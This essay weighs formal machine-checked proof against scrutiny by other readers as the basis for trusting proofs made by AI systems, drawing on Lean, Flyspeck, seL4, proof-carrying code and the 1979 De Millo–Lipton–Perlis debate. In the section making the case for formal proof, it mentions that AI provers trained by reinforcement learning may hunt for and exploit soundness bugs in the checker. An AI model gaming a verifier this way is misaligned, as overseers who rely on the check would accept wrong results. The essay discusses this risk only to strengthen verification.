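# Formal proof or social verification as the basis of trust between AI reasoners

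## What it means for one reasoner to trust another's proof

A proof is an argument meant to remove doubt about its conclusion. Most people who use a proved result have never gone through the proof. They believe the result either because a computer program has checked every step or because other competent readers have examined the argument, questioned it and built on it without finding a fault. Mathematicians and computer scientists have disagreed since the 1970s about which of these makes a proof credible. The question has become practical now that AI systems produce proofs and other long arguments faster than anybody can read them, and somebody has to decide which ones to use.

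A *reasoner* is a person or an AI system that draws conclusions and reports them to others. To trust another reasoner's proof is to rely on its conclusion without redoing the work. This definition deliberately covers both the student who accepts a theorem because a lecturer stated it and the reader who runs a checking program over the proof. The reader is included because the program repeats none of the search that produced the proof, and the reader has to trust the program itself. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified by the checking program Lean. He calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he does not know a result to be true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

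The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust.

### Who relies on whom

That description fits people relying on people. AI adds three further cases.

One AI may rely on another's work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents (language models that can use tools and run in a loop) a research topic and told them to make progress, with a fresh agent reviewing every result. Maier (2026) describes a stricter public project in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. An agent's claim counts there only once it has passed the proof checker Lean. About twenty hours after the start, the project had 457 checked lemmas, or intermediate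 results, and five refuted claims.

The person relying on an AI is often an *overseer*, someone responsible for deciding whether an AI system's output is relied on, but people also rely on AI in more ordinary settings. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Taylor explains how he and other mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers, with the mathematician supplying the theorem and the AI producing most of the checkable version of its proof.

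An AI may also rely on people. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Its AI proof takes its definitions from Mathlib, Lean's large shared library, where human experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI systems also depend on people more broadly, since they learned from theories that mathematicians had built and rebuilt over centuries, as Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

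An AI system that receives a proof can read millions of lines, but it may have the same blind spots as the system that wrote them. A person who receives one reads slowly but may know what the question was supposed to mean, and is the one responsible for the decision.

### Formal proof and social verification

A *formal proof* is written in an exact logical language so that a program can check every step. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a finite sequence of statements A₁, …, Aₙ, where each Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". For example, if P and "P implies Q" are axioms, then the three lines P, "P implies Q", Q are a formal proof of Q. Checking such a sequence requires no insight, but formal proofs of real theorems are so long that people use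 computers to check them.

A *proof assistant* is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is one example. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists Isabelle, HOL Light, Rocq and several more, and calls Lean the most popular among mathematicians. Part of its attraction is its library, Mathlib, which by his count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. A proof can cite a standard inequality from Mathlib.

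A proof assistant's *kernel* is the small part that decides whether a proof is valid. If an AI system tries a thousand ideas before finding a Lean proof, the kernel checks only the finished proof. As Gusev and Bernal Neira write, "nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning, only the checker". Users don't have to rely on the kernel alone. *Lean* (2026), a set of slides by Lean's creator, de Moura, lists among Lean's features that users can export proofs and check them independently. An *independent checker* is a separately written program that does this.

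The *formal statement* is the exact sentence, with its definitions, that a formal proof proves. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right at first glance, but it lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. The statement is therefore false, because a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Lean would reject any attempted proof, which would expose this error, but it would give no such warning if an error made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem.

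*Social verification* is gaining confidence in a claim because other reasoners have read, questioned, reused and failed to refute it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) describe a quick example in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. That same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had verified themselves, and one of them later sharpened the result with an explicit constant. The account involves no proof assistant. The result was believable because named people who knew the subject had examined the argument in detail and could explain where its ideas came from.

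### Why checking can cost less than finding

Either basis of trust would be pointless if checking an argument took as much work as finding it. A story in Pomerance's *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020), shows why checking usually takes less. At a school mathematics contest, Pomerance had five minutes to factor 8051. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever method, lost his nerve, switched to trying divisors one at a time, and ran out of time. That method is slow here because the smaller factor, 83, is the twenty-third prime, so someone who tries the primes in order fails twenty-two times before finding it.

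One multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8051. The pair of numbers is a *certificate*, an object that lets the receiver check a claim without trusting its author. The check works even if the author guessed the numbers or is a known liar.

The gap between checking factors and finding them widens quickly as numbers grow. For a 100-digit number that is the product of two 50-digit primes, multiplying the primes by the school method takes 2,500 single-digit multiplications, while finding them by trying every divisor in turn takes at least about 10⁴⁹ divisions. Better methods, including the sieves in Pomerance's title, need far fewer steps than that, but still far more than the multiplication.

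P versus NP, a famous open problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In 1956, before the problem had a name, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could hand over their work on yes-or-no questions to machines entirely. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 recounts the letter in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Most researchers think no such general shortcut exists, but nobody has proved it. An argument about trust only requires that finding proofs be much harder than checking them in the cases people care about.

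In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, ruling out an exception that had troubled number theorists for decades. The mathematician Ben Green cut the eight-page proof to five pages, which an expert can read in a few hours, as 新智元 notes in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, has 17 million lines of code that nobody will read, but one independent checker checked it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, as Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

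Checking a formal proof can still take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, his own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. People also still have to read some of the material, though much less of it. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) lists the definitions, the axioms and the statement as the parts they must read. Kallel and El Louadi measured that share for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the files holding the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The smaller figure doesn't show how hard the files are to read, since a page of unfamiliar definitions can take an expert days.

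A receiver may also accept a weaker check. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* arranges the options on a "trust spectrum", from numerical tests, through computer algebra, to proof assistants. To check that 8051 = 83 × 97, a numerical test might compare only the last digits. Both 3 × 7 and 8051 end in 1, so the answer passes. This test takes a second and catches most wrong answers, but it would also pass 73 × 87, which equals 6351.

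### What the receiver may want to know

Suppose a classmate answers a factoring problem from a contest with "83 × 97". Multiplying the numbers shows whether the arithmetic is right, but not whether the contest asked about 8051 or 8015, whether the classmate's next answer deserves belief, or how anyone could have found the factors in five minutes. A receiver of any proof may want to know all four things, and evidence for one can be worthless for another. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) makes a related complaint about research announcements that bundle an AI's argument, a readable manuscript and a formal certificate, since each bears on a different question.

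The kernel of a proof assistant checks whether the steps of a proof are valid. Kallel and El Louadi, though unenthusiastic about machine-made mathematics, call the kernel's guarantee the strongest that mathematics has. Human readers can also judge validity, but with less certainty.

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what somebody wanted to know. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have treated this conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the 1970s. Lean verified all 73,000 lines, but, as 新智元 remarked, people still had to compare the theorem in the code with the theorem in the paper.

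Tao describes a formally verified proof as one whose correctness "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". This independence is a great merit, but it also means that the proof is no evidence of the author's diligence. An AI system that submits a valid certificate today may submit a confident error tomorrow in a domain where no certificate exists. For an overseer, the system's general reliability often matters most, because most of what an AI system does (summaries, plans, advice, judgements about what to do next) comes without a proof. Evidence of that reliability can come from track records and from the opinions of others who have used the system's work.

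*Why does the result hold?* Pomerance's clever way to factor 8051 was to notice that it equals 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Somebody who has seen this can factor 8091 in their head, as 90² − 3² = 87 × 93. The bare certificate for 8051 would not have taught them the method. Tao expects verified proofs of major theorems that no human understands well enough to explain, and people disagree sharply about how much would be lost.

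A formal proof settles nearly everything about the steps, but little or nothing about the other three points. Scrutiny by other reasoners can address all four, but it can be wrong about any of them and takes up experts' time. Much of the disagreement between the two camps arises because they have different points in mind when they ask whether a proof deserves trust.

### Where the dispute began

The quarrel began over software in the 1970s, when some computer scientists hoped to make programs dependable through program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, first presented in 1977, replied that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process that long, unreadable verifications could never go through. One critic, who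 had replied in a *Letter to the Editor*, later complained that they had framed the debate as one between sensible engineers who ignored verification and an unrealistic view of it that only its most naive advocates held.

For decades, proofs were slow to find, so there were only so many to check, however hard the checking was. AI has removed that limit. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. According to company figures reported by Friedman, its models worked for an average of three hours on each result. Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with any Lean code. Gusev and Bernal Neira, working as a pair with commercially available agents, took only weeks to produce a body of work that they estimate would take them months to review. Tao describes a shift from proof scarcity to proof abundance, and warns that journals, prizes and hiring all assume scarcity.

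The October release prompted DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper with a third colleague, to return to the question. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that when arguments take no effort to produce and human attention stays finite, readers will inevitably fail to keep up with separating signal from noise, and that a machine's approval of an unreadable proof conveys a single bit of information. Those who favour formal proof can answer that formalization has sped up as well. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years by Hales's estimate, while Anthropic's system wrote the one for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At that rate, machine checking can keep pace with machine production in a way that human reading cannot.

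## The case for relying on formal proof

The main argument for formal proof is that a proof certificate is worth the same whoever made it, so the receiver doesn't have to judge whether its author is honest, skilled or well-meaning. People find these qualities hard to judge in a colleague and harder to judge in an AI system.

De Moura gives the example of the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon, who resolved a problem that carried a $1,000 prize from Erdős and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. They describe this as "vibe coding", letting an AI write code without paying much attention to the details. Nobody would accept a referee's report produced that way, but Lean checked the proof. De Moura comments that without the verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics. Kleppmann (2025) makes the same point about software in *Prediction*. He argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates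 nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

If a check almost never passes a wrong proof, a reader hardly needs to know who wrote the proofs that pass. Suppose a fraction *f* of an author's proofs are wrong, and a check passes every correct proof but also a fraction *m* of the wrong ones. The chance that a proof that passed is wrong is then *fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*). With a referee who misses one wrong proof in five, about 1% of the proofs that pass are wrong if the author is wrong 5% of the time. If the author is wrong half the time, the figure is about 17%, so a reader of the referee's report needs to know who wrote the proof. With a program that passes one wrong proof in a million, the chance of error after a pass is about one in a million for the author who is wrong half the time. Even for an author who is wrong 99% of the time,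 it is only about one in ten thousand.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument holds only if *m* stays tiny even when an author is looking for faults in the checker. AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for success, may look for such faults. De Moura warns in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that they "will exploit every shortcut", and he therefore regards the soundness of Lean's kernel as essential for AI safety.

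### The prover and the kernel

Proof assistants keep *m* small by separating the search for a proof from the check. The receiver, or someone the receiver trusts, first fixes the formal statement. A *prover*, which can be a person, a language model, an ordinary search program or a mixture of these, then looks for a proof. If it succeeds, it hands over a *proof object*, a complete record of the inferences. The kernel checks that each inference follows a rule of the logic and that the conclusion matches the statement.

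A proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" is small enough to follow in full. In Lean it can look like this, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies":

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The first line is the formal statement. The second is the proof object. Its opening words, `fun h =>`, mean "suppose that h is a proof of p ∧ q". The kernel works outwards from h:

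| Part of the proof object | What it proves | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | p ∧ q | This is the assumption |
| `And.right h` | q | From "A and B", infer B |
| `And.left h` | p | From "A and B", infer A |
| `And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)` | q ∧ p | From A and B separately, infer "A and B" |
| `fun h => …` | p ∧ q → q ∧ p | If assuming A leads to B, infer "A implies B" |

The last row matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the prover had put `And.left h` first and `And.right h` second, the kernel would have rejected the proof regardless of who wrote it, because the first position requires a proof of q and `And.left h` proves p.

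Lean's users rarely write proof objects by hand. For this theorem they could type `tauto`, a command that searches for a proof and writes the proof object for them. A bug in `tauto` might waste their time, but it could not by itself make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever `tauto` produces. The same is true of an AI prover. The proof of a serious theorem cites earlier theorems and runs to millions of steps, but the kernel checks each step in the same way as the five above.

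The principle behind this design is called the *de Bruijn criterion*, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the early proof-checking system Automath in the late 1960s. Under this criterion, a proof assistant should produce proofs that a simple, independent program can check. A person can read all of a simple checker or write another from scratch, and a checker that is independent of the prover won't repeat a mistake in the prover's code. A system that runs a long calculation and reports "true" without producing a proof object fails the criterion, because its users have to trust the entire program.

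### Two parties that do not trust each other

In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee turned this design into a protocol between strangers. An operating system sometimes has to run an outsider's program inside its protected core, where a bad program could read or overwrite anything. It can check every memory access as the program runs, but that slows the program down. It can require a digital signature, but that shows only who supplied the program, not whether it is safe.

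Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed *proof-carrying code*. The operating system publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain regions of memory. The program's supplier sends it with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof once and then runs the program at full speed. Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic to pass on, and checking each proof took one to three milliseconds.

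Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, points out that the receiving computer needs neither cryptography nor advice from any outside agent. It works out from the program itself what must be true for the program to be safe and requires a proof of exactly that, so a supplier can't substitute a valid proof about some other program. If someone alters the program in transit, the receiver rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program is also safe.

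The supplier does the hard part, which is finding the proof. A supporter of proof-carrying code writes in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has to verify every possible program, because developers can design their own systems to be verifiable. The comment responds to the objection that finding proofs is hopeless in general, since no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop running (the *halting problem*). A receiver can reject any program whose supplier has no proof, although some of those programs are safe.

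A tool named Comparator now gives Lean users a similar arrangement for AI provers. The receiver writes a challenge, a Lean file with gaps, and the prover returns a solution with the gaps filled. In one of de Moura's examples, the prover must supply a number called `large` and a proof that 37 is less than `large`. The solution sets `large` to 38 and proves that 37 < 38. Comparator then checks the solution against the challenge, so a prover can't get credit for proving something else.

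### The Kepler conjecture

The history of the Kepler conjecture persuaded some mathematicians of the value of formal proof. In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, part of which he did with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data, which ruled out thousands of possible arrangements one by one.

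The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, assigned twelve referees to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After about four years their chairman, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. They had found no serious mistake, but they had run out of energy to keep checking. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

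Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof of the conjecture. A similar project was already under way for the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. The formal proof is about 60,000 lines long and written for the proof assistant Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

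Flyspeck was much larger. It ended in August 2014 with about 500,000 lines of proof scripts. The team had to formalize both the text and the computer calculations, and checking one family of inequalities took around 5,000 processor-hours. They also corrected errors in the original text, none of them fatal. The finished proof uses two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. One result from Isabelle enters HOL Light as an assumption, so a careful reader still has to confirm that the two versions of that result agree. But anyone with enough computer time can rerun the rest without having to sustain four years of effort.

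The episode is about as favourable to formal proof as any could be, because the difficulty lay in a large amount of calculation, which computers check much better than people do. Twelve referees with four years could easily have checked a ten-page proof built on one good idea.

Hales returned to the subject in October 2026 in his essay on Lean, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog that is sometimes misattributed to Tao. Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". To examine whether Lean is reliable, he starts with its logic. Most mathematicians use set theory as their foundation, but Lean uses a *type theory*, in which every expression has a type, such as "number" or "proposition", and the rules forbid combining expressions of the wrong types.

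Axiomatic set theory and type theory both go back to a contradiction that Bertrand Russell found in 1901. If the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Set theorists responded with axioms that block the construction of such a set. In type theory, its definition is a syntax error.

A mathematician might still worry that an unfamiliar logic can prove theorems that the familiar one cannot. Hales refers such readers to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate the standard axioms of set theory into a type theory of the kind that Lean uses. Werner also translated a version of that type theory into set theory with extra axioms, which say that some extremely large infinite sets exist. A contradiction in that version would therefore yield a contradiction in set theory with those extra axioms, which would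 also alarm mathematicians who don't use Lean. However, the translations only cover the logic on paper, and a programmer can still make a mistake when implementing it in software.

### What formal verification costs

For decades the best practical argument against formal proof was the amount of work it took. Hales describes how quickly that has changed in mathematics. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. had an AI formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly primes are spread among large numbers, but people had to step in whenever it got stuck. In March 2026 the company announced a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, about a week after finishing the 8-dimensional case. The new proof had about 500,000 lines, as many as Flyspeck, and was later pruned to about 200,000.

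In software, the standard example of how much work formal proof used to take is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 435 lines of code per person-year. Supporting another type of processor requires more proof. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, showed in 2024 that the version for 64-bit Arm processors meets its specification, but it did not finish proving that this version stops an application from learning information without authorisation until August 2026.

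*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Smith writes that formal verification had been out of reach for "almost everyone". Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project as evidence that verification no longer takes years of expert effort.

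The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes its input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into formal statements that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. The project took a few weeks.

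The words "any input" make this much stronger than a test, because a proof covers every possible input and fuzzing samples only a tiny share of them. There are about 10²⁴ different inputs of exactly ten bytes, and a computer trying a billion per second would need 38 million years to get through them. Trying to prove the statements also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One of them let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote patches for the bugs it found, but a proof about a patched library doesn't protect anyone still running the old version.

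OpenNET reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions typically needs 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 team produced around 10,000 lines per person-year, and at that rate 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison makes Claude look more productive than it was, because machine-written proofs tend to be long-winded and a no-crash theorem is weaker than what the seL4 team proved. The seL4 proofs establish that the code does what its specification requires, whereas a library could satisfy a no-crash theorem even if it decoded every photograph as a black square.

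The 123-library proofs are also limited to code that the chosen entry points reach. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks. Anthropic and Theorem themselves note that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V, and link to glibc, the usual C library on Linux (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

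Leip's own project, at the security firms Zellic and V12, shows how much that difference matters. The glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 316 instructions on the team's x86 processor, while the version in musl, a simpler C library, takes 14 on RISC-V. The team has nevertheless published a Lean proof that covers an x86 program from launch to exit, including glibc's start-up work. The theorem assumes one particular model of processor. It doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, but it guarantees that every run that gets past that point ends as specified.

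These projects all verify the compiled program, which is the instructions that the processor executes. This makes the proofs longer, but nobody has to trust the compiler. Earlier researchers instead proved a compiler correct, as with CompCert, a compiler for C.

People still have to trust the checker, the model of the machine and the statements being proved. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues report how much this amounts to in a large case. Their AI agents proved security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service, in about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. Leip adds that much of this effort is needed only once, since a team can reuse the checker and the machine model for the next program.

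### What the position concedes

Supporters of formal proof accept that it certifies only what someone has stated formally, and people who verify software for a living stress this most. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an engineer at Anthropic who had an AI formalize a piece of the company's software and got sixteen sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs but deny that it shows the code is correct, because a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the main difficulty becomes choosing what to specify and which assumptions to make.

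The model can be wrong even if the specification is right. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the developer of a software-testing library distinguishes the specification, the implementation and the reality people care about, and argues that the gaps between them are a substantial difficulty for every formal method. He also thinks AI models have far too many parameters for present tools to verify usefully.

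*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about formal verification but argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified". They should instead say which properties have been verified and list what the proof assumes. Keles writes that readers used to assume a project like seL4 had proved something worth proving, because the work was so demanding and the researchers had staked their reputations on it. Other experts reviewed those projects and built on them, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than that small community of experts can review in the same way.

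## The case for relying on scrutiny by a community

Keles complains that expert readers can no longer keep up with verified software. De Millo and colleagues had a similar worry in 1979, but they went further and argued that program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would ever read the proofs. They based this prediction on a theory of why people believe theorems, and the theory has held up better than the prediction.

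### How a theorem comes to be believed

The argument starts from how often good mathematicians are wrong. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the fatal flaw only eleven years later. In 1945 Hans Rademacher thought he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and *Time* magazine announced it. Short proofs are no more reliable than long ones, since geometers from Ptolemy to Legendre produced neat, persuasive and wrong proofs of Euclid's parallel postulate. De Millo and colleagues infer that a proof by itself does little to raise confidence in a theorem, and that confidence grows through what other mathematicians do with the proof.

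"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) describes a proof as a message. A mathematician who has found one sketches it for friends on a blackboard or a napkin. If they are unimpressed, a wise mathematician reconsiders it. If they find it believable, a draft circulates, then referees read it, then a wider audience does. Readers who accept the proof restate it in their own terms, which often produces new proofs. Quadratic reciprocity is a law about which numbers leave the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by a prime. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of it, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. Other readers generalise the theorem, use it as a step in longer arguments or apply it in another field. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing into set theory in the 1960s, hardly anyone understood it. Later researchers recast it in algebraic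 terms, connected it with familiar logic and found uses for it, and graduate students now learn it as routine.

A false theorem could be caught at any of these points. A referee may skim the page with the mistake on it, but someone who builds on the theorem may derive a result that contradicts a known one, and will then go back and look for the error.

Reading a proof doesn't always reveal its mistakes, as one of the paper's own stories shows. An American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's work, though both had good reason to look for one. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only after a third group obtained another proof, which agreed with the American result.

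The process also leaves most theorems out. De Millo and colleagues cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, of which only a tiny fraction were ever believed by any sizable group. Readers choose what looks simple and attractive, so social verification does little to check an important result that most of them would find tedious.

### Why proofs of programs would go unread

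Proofs of programs seemed extremely tedious. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back to 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will tell a colleague about the proof, restate it or borrow an idea from it, and the programmer can only believe it blindly or not believe it.

Supporters of verification hoped to start with small algorithms, whose proofs people did read, and to assemble the proof of a large system from the proofs of its parts. De Millo and colleagues replied that large systems differ in kind from small algorithms because they consist mostly of patches, special cases and error messages. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications also change daily, and changing one line can wreck a program, so De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why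 a proof about one day's version should help with the next day's. If so, nobody would have a reason to read anybody else's verification, and no community could form.

The journal printed replies that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Lamport, Maurer and others, 1979). W. D. Maurer, who taught program verification, went through the paper almost line by line. If a programmer changes one subroutine, he wrote, the others keep their entry and exit conditions, and their proofs still hold. A program with *n* subroutines needs *n* + 1 proofs, one for each subroutine and one for the main program. He compared unread proofs to the machine code that compilers produce, which nobody reads either, though people disliked that at first and only later learned to trust compilers.

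Maurer also denied that verification never sends anyone running down a corridor. He had once left a colleague who couldn't work out why a certain 11-line sorting program always stops, and was a mile down the interstate when he saw the answer and turned back. The program compares neighbouring numbers in a list of 100 and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Its position in the list, *I*, moves backwards as well as forwards, so it isn't obvious that *I* ever reaches 100, where the program ends. Maurer let *U* be the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and looked at 2*U* − *I* + 99:

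| What the program does | Change in *U* | Change in *I* | Change in 2*U* − *I* + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds no swap to make and moves on | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swaps two numbers and steps back | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swaps the first two numbers and moves on | −1 | +1 | −3 |

While the program is running, *I* is at most 99 and *U* is at least 0, so the quantity is never negative. It is a whole number that drops at every step, so the program has to stop.

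De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer's anecdote supported their own argument. He had mulled over this program, they said, because it was short, clean and interesting. They doubted he would have done the same for a report writer buried in an accounting package, the kind of code they had seen and found valuable but very boring. This answers the anecdote well, but they did not answer Maurer's better argument, the comparison with compilers. A proof that nobody wants to read can still be useful if people have grounds to trust the program that checked it.

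Leslie Lamport's letter attacked the theory itself. He wrote that a theorem's correctness should not be settled by "a general election", and that a program without a demonstration of why it works is only a conjecture. He then applied the paper's standard to the journal, whose policy for publishing programs, printed in the same issue, prescribed Fortran dialects and indentation but required no argument that a program was correct. He argued that if mathematicians' standards were good enough, programmers should at least have to convince their readers. Lamport is right that agreement doesn't make a theorem true. But De Millo and colleagues were mainly asking how people come to have confidence in a theorem, and in 1979 people could usually get that confidence only through other people.

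In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer attacked program verification on different grounds. He argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm but can't guarantee what a running program will do, because a running program is a physical process. That is true, but it gives social verification no advantage, because a community of careful readers can't guarantee a machine's behaviour either. A contributor to a 2019 mailing-list thread titled *Fetzer* sided with Lamport, and with Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, on what it takes to prove something. The contributor agreed with the 1979 paper that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but wasn't very worried about it.

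### What became of the predictions

The categorical predictions that De Millo and colleagues made in 1979 failed. They wrote that a verifier would never output "VERIFIED" for a real-life program, but this has now happened for seL4 and for the libraries that Claude verified. They thought that no community could form around formal proofs, but Mathlib's contributors constantly use one another's work. They saw no reason to believe that a big verification could be the sum of small ones, but every large Lean proof is built from lemmas proved separately.

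They also told their critics that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. Some evidence appeared later, and a reader described it in a comment on Lipton (2019), *A Polemical Overreach?* A tool called Csmith generates random C programs and compares the results from different compilers. It found bugs in every compiler its developers tried. After about six processor-years of testing, however, it had found no case in which the verified part of the compiler CompCert produced wrong code.

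Perhaps the predictions failed because so little evidence supported them. The University of Edinburgh's teaching note *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper* points out that De Millo and his co-authors argued informally from experience and gave one short example of an ugly formula from a verification. Many of the students who read the paper still accepted it uncritically.

The arguments about specifications have held up much better. What a person wants from a program is informal and the specification is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. Maurer conceded this at once, writing that verifiers can prove that a program meets its specification but "we have no way of proving what users want". De Millo and colleagues added that such a proof is valuable only if the program and the specification have independent origins. If the same person keeps adjusting both until they agree,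 they may agree only because both contain the same misunderstanding. The same risk arises when one AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof.

They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which people who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards. The designers of the programming language Euclid, for example, had left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

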